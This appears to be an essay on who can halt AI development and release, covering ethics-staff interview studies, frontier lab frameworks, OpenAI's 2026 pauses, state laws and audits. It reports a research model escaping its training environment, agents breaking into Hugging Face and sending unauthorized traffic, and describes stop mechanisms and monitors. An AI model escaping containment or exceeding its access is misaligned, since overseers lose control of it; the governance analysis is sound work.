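Technology companies began creating jobs in AI ethics, often called "responsible AI", in the late 2010s. Three interview studies describe how the people in these jobs fared. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with staff in late 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports that launch priorities, performance metrics and frequent reorganizations made it harder to put AI ethics into practice. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examines whether the newer, more formal ethics reviews changed any products.

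| Study | Sample | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organizations | Six product managers, four engineers, four policy staff, three lawyers, three researchers, and two each from AI strategy, human resources, and marketing and sales |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, four of them outside AI ethics | Engineers, researchers and programme managers, nearly all with graduate degrees |
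| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 people at eight companies | Mainly product or project managers (ten), engineers (nine) and researchers (four) |

Lawyers are missing from the last row because Ahlawat and colleagues chose not to recruit legal and policy teams. Even so, no single occupation dominated the work, and many people did it on top of another job. In the 2019 interviews, 11 of the 26 interviewees volunteered their time and 14 worked alone.

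All three studies found people partly through referrals. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 participants, since many declined, citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Frustrated staff may have been more willing to talk than contented ones. The interviews are good evidence of how a launch dispute unfolds, but not of how often objections succeeded.

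Product managers controlled the money and the timetable, so ethics staff had to persuade them. One former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. A director at another large company said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, although academics had publicly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

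People who pushed to stop a release took a personal risk. A worker the study calls Dave had started his company's AI ethics work, then left because he expected to find a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower. He said he had no protection, and that people in his position were often too junior to tell a team to "pull the plug". Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalized groups, who were also often the most committed to the work.

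Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed what would help. Several groups wanted people at many levels to have a veto, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members, and wanted nobody to be able to overrule a decision to stop.

A veto that anyone can use and nobody can overrule would also block many good releases. Suppose 20 people hold one, and each wrongly objects to one good release in 20. If they judge independently, they would block 64 percent of good releases. Colleagues talk to each other, so their mistakes would overlap and the real figure would be lower. In a rocket launch, every station can have a veto because its operators check their own equipment against criteria set beforehand. The workshop's proposal would need similar limits on what each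 person may object to.

### What won them influence

Ethics staff had more success when they presented a problem as a fault in the product. One researcher told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them "make a better product". Ahlawat and colleagues found that the threat of regulation and crises that had already reached the press also worked. But an argument about quality is little use to someone who thinks the product shouldn't exist, and several people Ali and colleagues interviewed described cases where the right answer was not to use AI at all.

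Some companies had made an ethics review part of every release, alongside the reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. The review was usually optional at first. One interviewee recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to come, until senior managers made it compulsory. Designated reviewers then approved each stage and could require essential changes before launch. This was the closest any of these staff came to having sign-off on a release. They gained it much as personnel managers gained equal-opportunity work, by having a procedure ready.

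Release rules didn't always give the people working on risk authority over the release. A scientist at a company with well-defined rules was given three months to reduce the risks of a major product and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Some interviewees accepted this arrangement. They saw their role as providing information and thought product managers should make the final decision, since those managers also had to weigh cost and benefits to users.

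Ethics staff could easily lose whatever influence they had. An intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months, and each reorganization broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs, some soon after the interview.

### Who decides at the leading companies

By 2026 the leading AI companies had written down who decides whether a dangerous model may go ahead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI issued that version in April 2025 and has been rewriting it since August 2026. The advisory group's members are company leaders, so it has more standing than the ethics teams of 2019, but its role is still advisory.

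The board committee has a stronger right: it can halt a release even if the release meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, when it changed its corporate structure. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chaired the committee at the time, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped or changed a release.

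Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to inform the board and a trust that helps choose the board. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a physicist and company co-founder. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which left its leaders freer to continue when a rival did. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches a listed level of dangerous capability, the appropriate internal council must approve its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release.

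These are real sign-offs, but executives and senior AI researchers hold nearly all of them. Privacy staff and lawyers, who lead much of the oversight in organizations that use AI, have no comparable role in these documents. The people who judge whether a model is too dangerous often come from the same occupation as its builders, so they are more likely to understand the evidence and to want the model finished.

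### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the first pause was a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to the August 7 test results of an unreleased model called Astra. The results were so strong that OpenAI couldn't rule out the "critical" level of cyber risk in its framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

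On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause. It covered "some aspects" of training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), so most of the company kept working. OpenAI also moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

OpenAI also now requires staff to stop a flagged process if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. An engineer who is unsure therefore no longer needs to make a case for stopping it. The chief scientist and a vice-president of research explained the changes to reporters, which again suggests that researchers control this work.

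The next incident showed that a rule isn't enough. On September 20, a research model escaped its restricted training environment and the mechanism meant to stop it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that an alert did not lead to the expected stop. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

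Its replacement is a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, as OpenAI's *Control Room* explains. Monitoring software can raise an alert or pause a job by itself, and models stop by default if the central system breaks down. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026).

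When software pauses a job, no employee has to risk a career to do it, which removes much of the reluctance that kept refinery workers from stopping dangerous work. But people still decide how sensitive the monitor should be and when a paused job may restart. A team under pressure could weaken the system by making the monitor less sensitive or restarting jobs too soon, without refusing a halt.

OpenAI has also added reviews at stages before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that no advanced reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents, though it called full safety cases an aspiration. By November, a model needed one review before it moved from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for each of these stages.

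The pauses show that OpenAI will interrupt expensive work for a week or two. They are weaker evidence of its safety staff's power, because both followed an alarming event and the leadership agreed to them. A harder test would be a case where the safety team wanted to stop a model and the chief executive wanted to ship it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "critical" on September 1, the first model to reach that level, and required stronger safeguards. Astra still went ahead, and customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

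### Employees who doubt their own models

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want their employers to stop training new models. Employees told her they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought the executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

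Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, including some outside the companies. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but it doesn't show how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree. The companies disputed the story's implication more than its facts. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

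Some of the doubters have spoken publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for hidden flaws in models, stayed, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Both are highly paid researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, so they can speak out in a way that Dave could not. But like the ethics staff before them, they relied on persuading, going public or leaving.

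Under one proposal, companies would keep their most powerful models internal and sell only what the models produce, which would make a veto over releases much less useful. A release veto would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Someone with the authority to stop a training run or an internal test has more control over this kind of risk than someone who approves the product.

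### What outside rules add

Three states have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models, and the White House has a voluntary accord. None of them gives a safety employee the right to block a model's release.

| Rule | What the company must do | Who gains a power to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; not punish certain whistleblowers | Nobody; safety staff can report with some protection |
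| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Nobody; the state gets reports and can seek fines |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | Nobody; auditors examine and report |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | Nobody automatically; it depends on the authority each company gives them |

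California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It would have addressed part of Dave's complaint, but only for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It gives no new protection to an employee who thinks a hiring model is biased.

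SB 53 gives safety staff some indirect leverage, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. If the framework promises a review before release, a manager who wants to skip it is proposing to violate state law. But the company can change the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. It could also write promises that are too vague to break from the start.

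In 2025, New York's legislature went further and passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. The ban would have applied to the company, like the duty to suspend in Europe's AI Act, but it would have given a worried employee a much stronger argument against a release.

The White House accord comes closest to specifying jobs. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the deadline, according to the December 2026 Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors and set up their teams before they know the standards. Their existing procedures may well shape what those standards require. A promise to the White House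 could also make a safety team harder to lay off, even if the team can only advise.

The strongest power to stop a release belongs to a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian and the European rules. The framework mainly covers models the company has released, but it also covers the risk that some internal models might get around human oversight.

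### A name, a date, a number and a used stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that such arrangements should be judged by whether a particular person could stop something. They ask every company three questions: who inside it can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A satisfactory answer has to contain four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, and not just a committee or a job title
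- the date when the arrangement took effect
- a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them
- a stop that the company has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or an admission that it has done neither

The list is meant to make empty answers easy to recognize. Any company can say it takes safety seriously, but it can give a name and a count only if it has made some arrangements. They consider the number of changed decisions more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops may only mean that earlier checks were poor.

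For now, they ask companies only to publish these answers, because one laboratory can do that alone without slowing down. Later, they want each laboratory to have an independent supervisor, required by contract and eventually by law, who could block a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive and would draw a salary from a fund that all the laboratories pay into.

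OpenAI's 2026 record meets some of the test because it includes dates and shows that the company has used its power to stop. The September failure is the best evidence for the fourth requirement, because OpenAI had a stop mechanism on paper that didn't work in a real incident. The published figure of 35 seconds is less useful because it measures how fast the switch works after someone decides to use it, and OpenAI had needed about two months to understand its agents' unauthorized traffic.

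Companies have a mixed record on naming who can stop a release. OpenAI's framework refers to "OpenAI Leadership", which Rosenbacke and colleagues would reject. Its board committee had a publicly known chair with a clear power to halt releases, but there is no public record of that power being used. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that no laboratory has described who outside the company can stop anything. That seems slightly too strong, since a university professor chaired this committee, although he did so as part of OpenAI's own governance. Anthropic could name its responsible scaling officer, who was also a founder with a large stake in the company's success. Google DeepMind's councils fail the first requirement as written.

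### Objections to the test

A company could pass the test by naming someone with no real influence, who would then take the blame for other people's decisions, like the safety driver in Uber's test car. Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate this and would have reviewers judge whether the person had considered the evidence and answered warnings in writing, regardless of the outcome. They also admit that heavy personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients to keep a good record.

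A drill can show that models stop within 35 seconds, but not that an executive would order a stop a week before a major launch. Hofling's study of nurses is a reason not to infer the second from the first. A record of real challenges would be better evidence, though a company might have few disputes either because its models are very good or because its staff rarely speak up.

Competition is a harder problem, because a contract binds only the laboratories that sign it, and one facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that the stops on training and release should take effect only once enough laboratories have signed. That would protect the first to sign from losing ground to the others, but it also lets each laboratory wait for others to sign first.

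Their main model is banking, where supervisors have such powers but may not use them. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea. They disclose this, and their interest doesn't make a company's answers harder to check. The test is a good way to expose a weak arrangement, but passing it would be only modest evidence that an arrangement is strong.

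### Auditors as a rival occupation

Outside auditors will soon do much of this work. The White House accord creates demand for them at six companies within weeks, and the Illinois law will make that demand annual. OpenAI has already started using outside assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and cooling-off periods, the kind of rules an occupation develops when it wants outsiders to trust it.

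The embedded assessors are competing for the title with accountants and IT auditors. The assessors are mostly AI researchers, who can find dangerous behaviours that nobody has listed. Accountants and IT auditors know how to sample records, document findings and stay independent of a client, and they already have professional associations and certificates. In Abbott's terms, the researchers are stronger in diagnosis, while the accountants have more established procedures. Accountants could do most of the work if the coming standards mainly require checking whether a company followed its own controls, but few could do it if the standards require judging whether a model is safe.

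Either group would compete with the companies' compliance and ethics staff, who now do much of the checking. An outsider's report may carry more weight with a board than a memo from a junior employee, and an executive can't reorganize an outside firm. But companies can easily ignore outsiders' advice. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said clients had not carried out some of their recommendations.

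Auditors don't yet rival the executives and researchers who decide on releases. American law requires public companies to file audited accounts, so a financial auditor can cause a client serious trouble by withholding an opinion. No American rule for AI developers makes a release depend on an auditor's approval. AI developers may also choose and pay their auditors, as Enron paid Arthur Andersen, which approved its accounts until both firms collapsed. NASA avoids this problem for its most critical software by giving the checking to a separate team with its own managers and budget.
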